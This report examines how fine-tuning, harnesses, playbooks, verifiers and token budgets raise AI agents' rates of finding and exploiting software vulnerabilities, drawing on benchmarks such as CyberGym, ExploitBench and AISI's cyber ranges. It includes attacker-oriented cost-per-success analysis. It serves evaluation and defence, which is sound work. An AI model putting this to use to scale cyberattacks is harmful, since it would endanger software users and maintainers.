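# How small changes in training data or agent software improve AI vulnerability discovery, and what this means for cyberattacks at scale

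## What finding a vulnerability involves and what surrounds the model

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce, for instance by reading another user's files or taking over the machine. Specialists have long looked for such flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, in which one program feeds another enormous numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Since 2024, agents have also looked for them. An agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it search a code base, run commands, read the results and try again. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence up to November 2026, concludes that by October 2025 agents had discovered, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention.

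This report examines the claim that a modest change in training data, or in the software around a model, can take the same model from occasionally finding a vulnerability to reliably finding many. Much discussion instead treats this ability as a property of the model, which rises when a laboratory releases a better one. The claim makes testing models more difficult, but it is too vague to test without a measure of how modest the change is and a baseline for "many".

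### The units of "small" and "large"

Researchers who retrain a model measure the change in training examples and hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that do most AI computation). Those who leave the model unchanged and rewrite its instructions count lines of text. Either change can also be measured in dollars. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) describe EvoHunt, a system that produced two sets of audit instructions, 1,616 and 2,177 lines long, for about $1,400 in total. With one of the two sets, an agent identified 23 of 371 known vulnerabilities, up from 6 without it.

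The $1,400 paid for a month of subscriptions to finished models. It excludes the cost of building those models and the labour behind the 813 public security advisories used as practice cases with known answers. The change is therefore small only for somebody who already has a capable model and a stock of solved cases. Finding 23 vulnerabilities instead of 6 is nearly a fourfold increase, but 23 is only 6.2% of the 371 the agent could have found.

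A count of findings is of little use until someone has confirmed them, so it should be reported with precision, the share of reported findings that are real. It should also be reported with the amount of computation used, including on failed runs. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve configurations of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, on ten tasks. On the four hardest tasks, the configurations that solved anything used between 14 and 86 million tokens per success (a token is a word or a piece of one). Failed runs used 94% of all the tokens on those tasks.

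Using these units, we can test the claim that, for a given base model, a change that is small in training examples, GPU hours, lines of code or dollars multiplies the number of confirmed findings, leaves most reports true, and does not raise the cost of each finding. Evidence against the claim would include an improvement that disappears when both versions of the agent get the same token budget, or one that appears on prepared exercises but never on current software.

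### One bug from start to finish

The worked example in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a simple memory-safety bug in an old version of GraphicsMagick, an open-source image-processing program. The bug, long since fixed, shows what each stage of vulnerability research requires.

Finding a vulnerability starts with choosing where to look. An image decoder is a sensible choice because it processes files that strangers supply. Choosing takes work because the median project in the CyberGym collection has 387,491 lines of code in 1,117 files, while the median repair changes 7 lines.

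The next step is to suspect a flaw. The decoder for one image format handles a labelled block of data that should hold at least five bytes, but it never checks the block's length. If the block is shorter, the program reads past the end of the memory it set aside. Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow. The heap is the pool of memory a program borrows from while it runs.

A suspected flaw becomes a finding when someone produces a proof of concept, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. Here it is a tiny image file, valid enough for the decoder to accept but malformed at the point that triggers the flaw. To check that the file works, testers compile the program with a sanitizer, a compiler feature that adds checks around memory operations and stops the program with an error report if a check fails.

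An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as secret data or control of the machine. Reading a few bytes too many does not by itself give an attacker either. To repair the flaw, a developer adds the missing length check, and then somebody must confirm that the check removes the cause without breaking the decoder. Lbath and colleagues rate discovery, validation, patching and patch validation separately. They count a working exploit as one form of validation, while much of the benchmark literature treats exploitation as a separate stage.

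This bug illustrates the gap between suspecting a vulnerability and confirming it. García-Carrasco and colleagues gave it to their twelve configurations three times each. Almost every run they examined, across their tasks, named the right function and stated the right hypothesis, though the task description had already pointed to the function. Even with that help, only 15 of the 36 runs on this bug produced a working file. In 13 runs, the agent never wrote the opening bytes that identify the format, so the decoder rejected every file before reaching the flaw. One of those runs submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong first byte. The test server returned only an exit code, which was the same whether the decoder had rejected the file or handled it safely. A more informative error message might have helped some of these runs succeed, though the study did not test that.

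The step from a crash to an exploit is larger. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities on five tiers, from executing the faulty lines to running code of the attacker's choice. It tests agents on 41 known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with V8's normal defences switched on. The eight tested models that were publicly available in May 2026 reached the faulty code on nearly every bug and often crashed the engine, mostly on one class of bug. Of these eight, only GPT-5.5 got past V8's internal sandbox and took control of the program's execution, and it did so on one bug. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41. Lbath and colleagues have since reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026, built complete exploits at close to Mythos Preview's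 rate on a benchmark of browser-engine bugs.

Success at a later stage also does not prove ability at an earlier one. In Lee and Brumley's tests, the agent received a description of the bug and the code of its repair, so the 18 exploits are not evidence that Mythos Preview would have found those bugs unaided. Human developers also fail at repair, the last stage. While evaluating agents, the CyberGym team found 18 historical repairs, in 15 projects, that had not fully fixed the vulnerability. Lbath and colleagues found little published measurement of how many agent-written repairs work.

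A small change can improve one stage of finding a vulnerability without improving the others. For example, better feedback on rejected files might considerably increase the number of confirmed bugs without improving the ability to choose promising code.

### The parts that someone can change

EvoHunt divides an auditing agent into a model, a harness and a playbook. The model is the language model itself. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, and changing them requires more training. Fine-tuning does this with relatively little computation by continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

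The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It gives the model access to the files, a command line and an isolated place to run code. It also determines which text to keep when a session grows longer than the model can process at once, and it may let the agent hand tasks to subordinate agents. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode are harnesses built for programming in general.

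The playbook is a text file that describes the audit method, covering which parts of a program to inspect first, when to stop searching and start confirming, and what evidence a report must contain. Wang and colleagues' EvoHunt study lists agent failures that look more like bad method than weak reasoning. An agent searches the wrong part of the program, settles for a neighbouring bug that nobody could exploit, or stops before it has built a test. The reason to treat the playbook separately is that it can address such faults without changing the weights or the harness.

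Two further parts should be named separately because experiments often change them unnoticed. One is the verifier, the automatic check that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Verifiers differ in what they can establish. A sanitizer establishes only that an illegal memory access took place. Lee and Brumley's verifier places a random secret in memory and requires the agent's code to return it, so a false claim of success is very unlikely to pass. An agent that can consult a verifier while it works also has a reason to discard a wrong idea, which an agent without one lacks.

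The other is the budget, which researchers may set in tokens, steps, hours or dollars. Changing it can affect results as much as a new model does. On a 300-task sample of CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of tasks at its minimal reasoning setting and 22.0% at its high one, with the same limit of 100 steps. A time limit can also mislead, because it rewards speed. García-Carrasco and colleagues tested one 27-billion-parameter model at full numerical precision and in a compressed form that generates text faster. The compressed version solved 8 of 12 hard runs and the full-precision version solved 4, but the two-hour limit had cut off seven of the slower version's runs. The researchers judged that speed was necessary for two of the four extra successes and that the other two came from better candidates. Lee and Brumley instead limit each attempt to 300 turns, because a spending limit penalises models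 with expensive tokens and a time limit penalises those with slow servers.

An experiment can show that one part of a system caused an improvement only if the other parts stayed fixed. EvoHunt does this when it compares the same agent with and without a playbook. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 does not isolate the effect of the model, because one ran in Codex and the other in OpenCode.

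### Precision, and the recall that nobody knows

Suppose a program contains 50 vulnerabilities, and an agent reports 20, of which 15 are real. Its precision is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real vulnerabilities it found, is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

Nobody can calculate what share of the flaws in a real browser or operating system an agent has found, because nobody knows how many there are. People can check the reports it delivers, though, so Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision, the share of results that hold up. They call a system capable when most of its results hold up, and expert when its results hold up as often as an expert's. Where no expert rate has been published, they use about 90%. A system whose results mostly fail gets no credit for autonomy, however much it does unaided. Precision varies widely in practice. About 5% of the reports that the curl project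 received in 2025 proved valid, compared with 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Because these are different projects, no single cause explains the gap, but it shows how much reliability matters to the volunteers who have to read the reports.

An agent can inflate its precision by being cautious. If it reports one certain bug and leaves out a hundred probable ones, its precision is 100%. Precision should therefore be reported with the number of findings and preferably some proxy for recall.

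Researchers usually test agents on known flaws. They give the agent a version of the software from before a repair, hide the repair, and see whether the agent finds the flaw. EvoHunt's 371 test cases work this way, and an agent gets credit only if it names the same component and root cause as the published advisory. Any other finding counts as a miss, even if it is a real vulnerability. One run missed its target but found a different flaw, which a later advisory confirmed. This score measures recall on the list of known flaws. As an estimate of recall for the software as a whole, it may be much too high or too low, because the flaws people have already found and published may not resemble those still hidden.

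People can disagree about whether a vulnerability is "real". When an agent reports a behaviour as dangerous, some maintainers consider it a deliberate feature for trusted users. Others attribute the fault to a component from another project.

### What the benchmarks measure

Many early tests of AI security skill used capture-the-flag tasks, exercises in which the goal is to recover a hidden string. These tasks are easy to score and always have a solution, but they are small and idealised. Cybench has 40 of them and NYU CTF Bench has 200, in code bases far smaller than those of working software. Skill at these exercises seems to carry over only partly to working software. When Wang and colleagues ran CyberGym with GPT-4.1 in four harnesses, the two designed for capture-the-flag tasks solved 7.2% and 9.0%, and the two general programming harnesses solved 7.4% and 9.4%.

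CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, found in 188 real software projects. In the standard task, the agent receives the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw (median 24 words), and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input counts if it causes a sanitizer crash in the old version but not in the repaired one, which ties the crash to that particular flaw.

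The benchmark has four levels, which differ only in the information the agent receives. The success rates below are for GPT-4.1, now an old model, in the OpenHands harness.

| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the repair | 3.5% |
| 1 | The code and a description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | In addition, the crash report, with functions, files and line numbers | 13.1% |
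| 3 | In addition, the repair and the repaired code | 17.1% |

A description of the flaw, about two dozen words long, nearly tripled the success rate. Such a description identifies where to look in several hundred thousand lines of code and usually what to suspect. It also establishes that a flaw exists, so an agent that keeps failing has reason to try another input rather than consider whether the code is sound. An agent looking for unknown bugs lacks this information and has no natural point at which to stop.

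Level 0 comes closest to discovery, but its score is not a discovery rate, because an agent that finds a different bug in the same code normally crashes the repaired version too and gets no credit. Scoring open-ended search properly takes a lot of computing time. In the first version of the *CyberGym* paper, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite the advice in fuzzing research to run each experiment 30 times, for 24 hours each time, as a reason for testing reproduction instead.

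They did run agents without a target, though, and the later version of the paper extends that trial. In the latest releases of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. Manual review reduced these to 7 and 22 distinct zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them), 4 of which both models found. The model with the better reproduction score also found more zero-days, which supports using reproduction as a proxy for discovery. The support is modest because the trial compared only two models and GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting.

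CyberGym has other limits. It covers only memory errors in C and C++ that a fuzzer could find, which leaves out most flaws in web applications and all flaws of pure logic. Some tasks are trivial. An empty file solves two of the ten tasks in the subset that García-Carrasco and colleagues used. The best models also already solve most of the benchmark. A web summary of Anthropic's results, *CyberGym*, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task. Even a very effective change to the harness can add little to a score near the top of the scale.

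Newer tests don't rely on a known answer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for security risks, describes a suite called FrontierCyber. The agent receives a security objective against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and nobody has planted a flaw or worked out a route beforehand. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither it nor the model it was compared with solved any in the top tier, "Elite".

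## How small gains multiply through checking, repeated attempts and longer runs

To confirm one vulnerability, an agent has to get several steps right in a row. It may need many attempts, and somebody then has to separate its real findings from the false ones. A modest improvement at any of these points can produce a much larger increase in the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, and elementary probability gives the size of the effect. The three derivations below use illustrative rates, not measured ones, to show how each effect works.

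### Chained steps

Suppose an agent must complete five steps to produce a confirmed finding: pick the right file, suspect the right flaw, work out what input would reach it, build that input and recognise the crash. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes all five in about 17% of its attempts (0.7⁵). At 90% per step, this rises to about 59% (0.9⁵). Improving each step's success rate by less than a third therefore yields about 3.5 times as many findings from the same number of attempts.

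The relative gain is larger in longer chains. Over ten steps, success rates of 70% and 90% per step give overall rates of 2.8% and 35%, a twelvefold difference. For small changes, raising the success rate of each of n steps by 1% raises the overall rate by roughly n%.

Few real changes improve every step. Improving a single step helps most when that step is much weaker than the rest. Suppose an agent must complete five steps, and four succeed 90% of the time but one succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent would finish 6.6% of its attempts. Perfecting the four strong steps would raise this to 10%, while improving the weak one to 50% would raise it to 33%. García-Carrasco and colleagues' runs on the GraphicsMagick bug had such a weak step. The missing format bytes caused most of the failures, and good work elsewhere in the run could not make up for them.

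Checking can make a chain of steps more likely to succeed without making the agent more skilled. An agent that notices a failed step can repeat it. If a step succeeds 70% of the time and the agent gets one more try after a failure, the step succeeds 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the time. A chain of five such steps then succeeds 62% of the time instead of 17%, for at most 30% more work on average. The agent needs only a reliable sign that a step failed, such as an error message or a crash report.

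Real steps are not independent, so multiplying their separate success rates can underestimate or overestimate the chance that the whole chain succeeds. An agent that understands a piece of code well enough to suspect the right flaw is probably also better at building the input, which makes the chain more likely to succeed than the product suggests. But in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark built on complete attack scenarios, models often do well on individual tasks and then fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors, so the product would be too high.

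### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while an agent that succeeds in 3% has a 95% chance. A short test could easily miss the difference between them, because in 20 attempts the weaker agent has an 82% chance of no successes and the better one has a 54% chance.

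The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. At $1 per attempt, that is $100 for the weaker agent and $33 for the better one. How much the better agent gains depends on the number of targets. Someone who tries each of 1,000 programs once can expect 30 successes instead of 10. For someone who tries one program 100 times, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 95%. It grows by about half rather than tripling because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

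Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines the expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Irregular recommends reporting this cost alongside the success rate and gives two measured cases for a leading model. In an exercise on the incorrect use of encryption, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In a harder exercise, which combined moving through a network with exploiting a recently published flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford these costs, even though both success rates look negligible.

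The second figure may be unreliable, because a rate of 4.16% could come from just one success in 24 runs. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the true cost per success anywhere from about $190 to nearly $40,000.

Using cost per success also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the cost of the run. Irregular considers the metric suited to attackers who have many possible targets, can retry, and need only an occasional success. It is poorly suited to a state agency's operation against one live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and permanently close the route. The metric usually suits the search for vulnerabilities, because an attacker can work on a private copy of the software, where nobody else sees the failed attempts.

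### False alarms

Repetition multiplies mistakes as well as successes. In a hypothetical program with 10,000 places to check, 20 contain a flaw. A weaker agent reports 10% of the flawed places and, by mistake, 1% of the sound ones. It produces 2 real findings and about 100 false ones, so about 2% of its reports are correct. A better agent reports 20% of the flawed places and 0.1% of the sound ones. It produces 4 real findings and about 10 false ones, so about 29% of its reports are correct.

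Adding a verifier that passes 95% of real findings and 2% of false ones would raise precision to about 49% for the weaker agent and 95% for the better one.

| Illustrative figures | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed places reported (of 20) | 2 | 4 |
| Sound places reported (of 9,980) | 100 | 10 |
| Precision without a verifier | 2% | 29% |
| Precision with a verifier | 49% | 95% |
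| Real findings after ten passes and the verifier | 12 | 17 |
| Precision after ten passes and the verifier | 39% | 90% |

Before any search, the odds that a given place contains a flaw are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A report from the weaker agent multiplies those odds by 10, because the agent is ten times as likely to report a flawed place as a sound one. A report from the better agent multiplies them by 200. Confirmation by the verifier multiplies the odds by another 47.5 in either case. Most of the better agent's advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms. Without a verifier, doubling the detection rate alone would have raised precision to 4%, while cutting false alarms alone would have raised it to 17%.

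Reviewers would have to read about 51 of the weaker agent's reports to find each real flaw, compared with 3.5 of the better agent's. That difference determines whether the search is worth running. With the verifier, they would read about two of the weaker agent's reports per real flaw and about one of the better agent's.

The last two rows of the table show the results if each agent goes over the whole program ten times, in independent passes, and the verifier judges each reported place once. The better agent finds most of the 20 flaws, and with the verifier, 90% of its reports are true. Without the verifier, the weaker agent's ten passes would produce nearly 1,000 reports, only 13 of them real findings. A verifier therefore makes repetition more useful, and a team that adds one may have good reason to run an old model many more times.

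### Why more attempts bring less and less

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For a single task with a fixed success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k is the average across all its tasks, which behaves quite differently from the value for a single task.

If an agent has a 10% chance per attempt of finding each of 10 bugs and no chance of finding another 90, then 100 attempts at each bug will find 10, nearly all of them in the first few dozen attempts. Applying the formula to the agent's average success rate of 1% would wrongly predict 63.

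Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how failure rates generally fall with repeated attempts. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a set of problems, the share left unsolved after k attempts often falls only as a power law, in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b, because some problems have success rates very close to zero. The researchers proved that the power law and its exponent depend on how success rates are distributed near zero, and they found the predicted pattern in the results of small models on 128 mathematics problems. If b were 0.3, halving the share of unsolved problems would take about ten times as many attempts.

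*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the first large study of repeated sampling, plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts for several models from the same family. The curves had similar shapes once they were shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. A sideways shift on that scale multiplies the number of attempts, so an improvement within a family, even a small one, is roughly equivalent to giving the weaker model a fixed multiple of the attempts.

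A common objection to this arithmetic is that attempts by the same model are correlated, which can reduce the gain from repeating them. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that when attempts at a problem are correlated, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is an upper limit on pass@k, and that pass@k can never exceed the share of problems the model can solve at all. In the sampling records they analysed, nearly all the correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. After they adjusted for difficulty, attempts at the same problem were close to independent. Attempts by agents that audit software might be more correlated, since each may start from the same playbook and open the same files first.

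Repeating attempts helps an agent find a bug only if its success rate on that bug is above zero. Raising the rate from 1% to 3% reduces the number of attempts needed, but raising it from zero to 1% lets the agent find a bug that it could not have found before, however many times it tried. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure the two kinds of improvement separately. They define a model's reach as the share of tasks it solves in at least two of five attempts, and its reliability as the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on both measures, mostly on the harder tasks, and needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve.

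### When the check is weak

pass@k counts a task as solved if one attempt succeeded, even if nobody could have said which. Bay and Yearick argue that this makes it a measure of what a model could achieve with a perfect verifier. Without one, a user has to choose among conflicting answers, perhaps by taking the most common. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A vulnerability that an agent notices in 3% of its attempts would lose every such vote.

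Repeated search suits memory errors because a sanitizer reports an illegal access even when the attempt that triggered it was unlikely to succeed. Logic flaws rarely produce such a signal. If an online shop lets one customer open another's invoices, the program runs normally, and someone has to know that the customer shouldn't have access. Suppose the best available check for logic flaws passes 70% of real findings and 30% of false ones. In the example of 10,000 places, precision after the check would be about 4% for the weaker agent and 48% for the better one, compared with 49% and 95% with the strong verifier. Results from memory-safety benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how much repetition would help with logic flaws.

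Even with a sanitizer, a very large search can produce thousands of true crash reports that a person still has to rank by importance.

### What a longer run buys

An agent with a larger budget can also use it on one long attempt. Some of the most direct measurements of longer attempts come from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI and Irregular each tested agents on a subset of their own private security tasks, with limits well above normal. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used harnesses that condense the older parts of a long session.

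Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about 8% more of AISI's tasks, measured as a share of all the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra budget than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they examined on the 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

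AISI acknowledges that it could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the model rather than the harness, and that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. The comparison between models is stronger evidence because the models ran in the same type of harness and differed in how much use they made of the larger budget.

AISI's later study of test-time compute, the computation an agent uses while working on a task, offers a likely reason for the logarithmic curve. *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 78 of AISI's security tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The number of tokens rises nearly in proportion to the time. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a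 minute and millions for an hour-long task, and a week's work would run into billions. Each increase in the token limit therefore brings another group of longer tasks within reach, although individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes between two reasons for rising token use. Agents may be taking on larger tasks, or they may be using more tokens for each hour's worth of human work. AISI's trend mostly reflects the larger tasks. A high token count on a difficult vulnerability therefore doesn't prove that the agent was wasteful, since a person would also have charged more for that job than for an easier one.

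Models also appear more capable with a larger token budget. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, that length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer tasks since an earlier post, which said its longest was 12 hours. It is more certain that larger budgets help, because the agents were still improving at 50 million tokens.

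### One long attempt or many short ones

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The 50 million tokens could instead be split into 25 attempts of 2 million each. If every task had a 5% chance of being solved in each short attempt, the 25 attempts would solve 72% of tasks, so they would be a better use of the tokens than one long run. If the agent instead always solved the same easy 5% of tasks and never the others, the 25 attempts would still solve only 5%, and the long run would be far better. The average success rate of a short attempt is 5% in both cases, so it isn't enough to decide between the two approaches.

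Experiments have had mixed results on whether several short runs work better than one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs sharing the same total budget on five benchmarks outside security. Of these, TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, is the closest to an auditing agent's work. With 10 million tokens in total, ten short runs solved 72% of its tasks at least once, while one long run solved 66%. The short runs did better only when the total exceeded roughly 5 million tokens, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse.

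*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tests four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are 10 to 1 that it has the best one, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. Every system kept improving up to the largest budgets, but by then each was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase when the researchers pooled the benchmarks. At that stage, starting new attempts would have been a better use of the tokens than continuing existing ones.

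These results are consistent with each other if a run has a useful length that depends on the task and the model. Splitting the budget into runs shorter than that ends every attempt too early. In longer runs, the agent mostly continues with an approach it should have abandoned. A harness that helps the agent recognize a failing approach might extend the useful length, though none of these experiments isolates that change.

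Cost per success followed the same pattern in AISI's and Irregular's tests on difficult tasks, falling as the budget grew and then rising again. Almost no run succeeds on a very small budget, while most of the extra money in a very large one goes to runs that have already failed in a way the agent cannot repair. In Irregular's $965 exercise, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 for all runs, because a run stops when it succeeds and a failing one continues to its limit.

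In a simple model, no run succeeds below some minimum budget, and above it the success rate grows with the logarithm of the budget. If most runs fail and use their full budget, the cost per success is lowest when the budget is about 2.7 times the minimum. An attacker who wants many cheap findings would therefore stop runs much earlier than an evaluator who wants to know the hardest task the AI can do. Each of the evaluator's runs still costs a modest amount. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, and Irregular's most expensive challenges approached $100 a run. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

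More computation helps on only some tasks. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, McFadyen and colleagues found that every model had stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more computation helps where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. It may help less in defensive investigation. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents on attack exercises and on BOTS v1, a set of investigations in which the agent must work out from recorded data what an intruder did. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the investigations at relatively low cost, and agents that spent more did not reliably do better. The paper recommends judging agents on such work by how well they find and confirm evidence, as well as by how much they spend.

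### Steady progress and sudden success

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks, are a harder test of chaining steps together. In the range called The Last Ones, the attacker must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database on a company network. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for it, and later about 20. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

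With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the agent. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps.

No model in that study finished either attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system attack in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in 3 of 10. Anyone who counted only completed attacks would have seen none for eighteen months and then a sudden jump.

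A rough calculation suggests that the jump did not require an equally sudden change in ability. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, GPT-4o's average of 1.7 steps would correspond to a success rate of about 63% per step, and Opus 4.6's average of 9.8 to about 91%. At 91% per step, an agent would finish the whole attack about 5% of the time, and ten attempts would probably all fail. Raising the rate to about 98% per step would be enough to finish 6 of 10 attempts. Real steps differ in difficulty, however, and the 9.8-step average came from a smaller token budget than AISI allows in its longest runs. No model AISI tested finished this range on less than 30 million tokens.

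Researchers had a similar argument some years earlier about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that the trend among smaller models could not be used to predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually came from the scoring. An addition problem with a five-digit answer counts as correct only if all five digits are right, so a steady rise in accuracy per digit produces a steep rise in correct sums, as in the chain of five steps. When they counted wrong digits instead, the same answers from the same GPT-3 models showed gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent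 appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

Small samples had contributed to the illusion, as some models that appeared unable to add scored above chance once the researchers gave them more test problems. Tests of security agents have the same weakness and often use far fewer attempts per task. If an agent fails all five attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. Irregular argues that a report of an unsolved task should state how much the evaluators spent before giving up, because failing after spending $2 means something very different from failing after spending $10,000.

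The objection about scoring is right about how ability grows, but it is less reassuring about attacks. The researchers who marked additions could give partial credit, but an attacker usually gains little from a partly completed attack. Someone who has completed 22 of the 32 steps towards a database does not have the data, although a password stolen on the way might be useful. All-or-nothing scoring matches what that person gains, and a small improvement in each step can turn repeated failures into a working attack. Partial success is more useful to a developer who wants to repair the software, because a crash that no one could exploit may still reveal the faulty line.

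Evaluators who want a warning before attacks start to succeed should therefore count completed steps as well as completed attacks, though step counts will not always give enough notice. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that gradual scoring removes some jumps in measured ability but leaves others. AISI's time horizons are a fairly gradual measure. In February 2026, AISI used them to estimate that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

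## How targeted training changes what a model can find

Retraining a model on security material can raise its success rate at every step of an audit, but how much it helps depends on what the model learns from. Researchers have mostly tried two approaches. In the first, the model imitates records of solved security tasks, or attempts tasks itself while a verifier scores the results. This has produced large gains from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. In the second, the model learns to predict whether a piece of source code is labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". This has produced high scores, but they mostly disappear when the safe example is the repaired version of the vulnerable one.

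### Imitating solved tasks

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt by an agent, including its reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. Researchers collect many trajectories, discard the failed ones and fine-tune a model on the rest to make it more likely to act as the successful agent did in the same situation. They don't have to judge each step, because success at the end is a rough sign that the earlier steps were useful.

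Capture-the-flag trajectories are scarce because organisers often take the machines offline after a competition, which leaves only the solutions that contestants wrote up. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used those write-ups to simulate 9,464 trajectories without running any commands. One language model played the contestant, and another, which was given the solution, made up the terminal's replies. For *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the group then rebuilt 658 old challenges as working environments. Two large open-weight models solved 274 of them, and the group kept 486 real trajectories.

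The group fine-tuned the same three base models on each set and tested them in the same harness on 323 capture-the-flag tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the models solved in a single attempt.

| Base model | Before training | After 486 real trajectories | After 9,464 simulated trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

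Training the 32-billion-parameter model on 486 examples raised the number of tasks it solved from 71 to about 103. Half of the additional tasks came from the easiest of the three benchmarks, which is aimed at high-school students.

Nineteen times as many examples added only another 1.5 percentage points for that model, and 4.3 for the smallest. Zhuo and colleagues report that performance rose almost in a straight line up to 486 trajectories. The gains must slow soon afterwards, since performance would otherwise reach 100% before 4,000 trajectories. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity, because a real trajectory may be more useful for training than a simulated one. Very small sets can also have no effect. After 100 trajectories, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.8%, slightly below its starting score.

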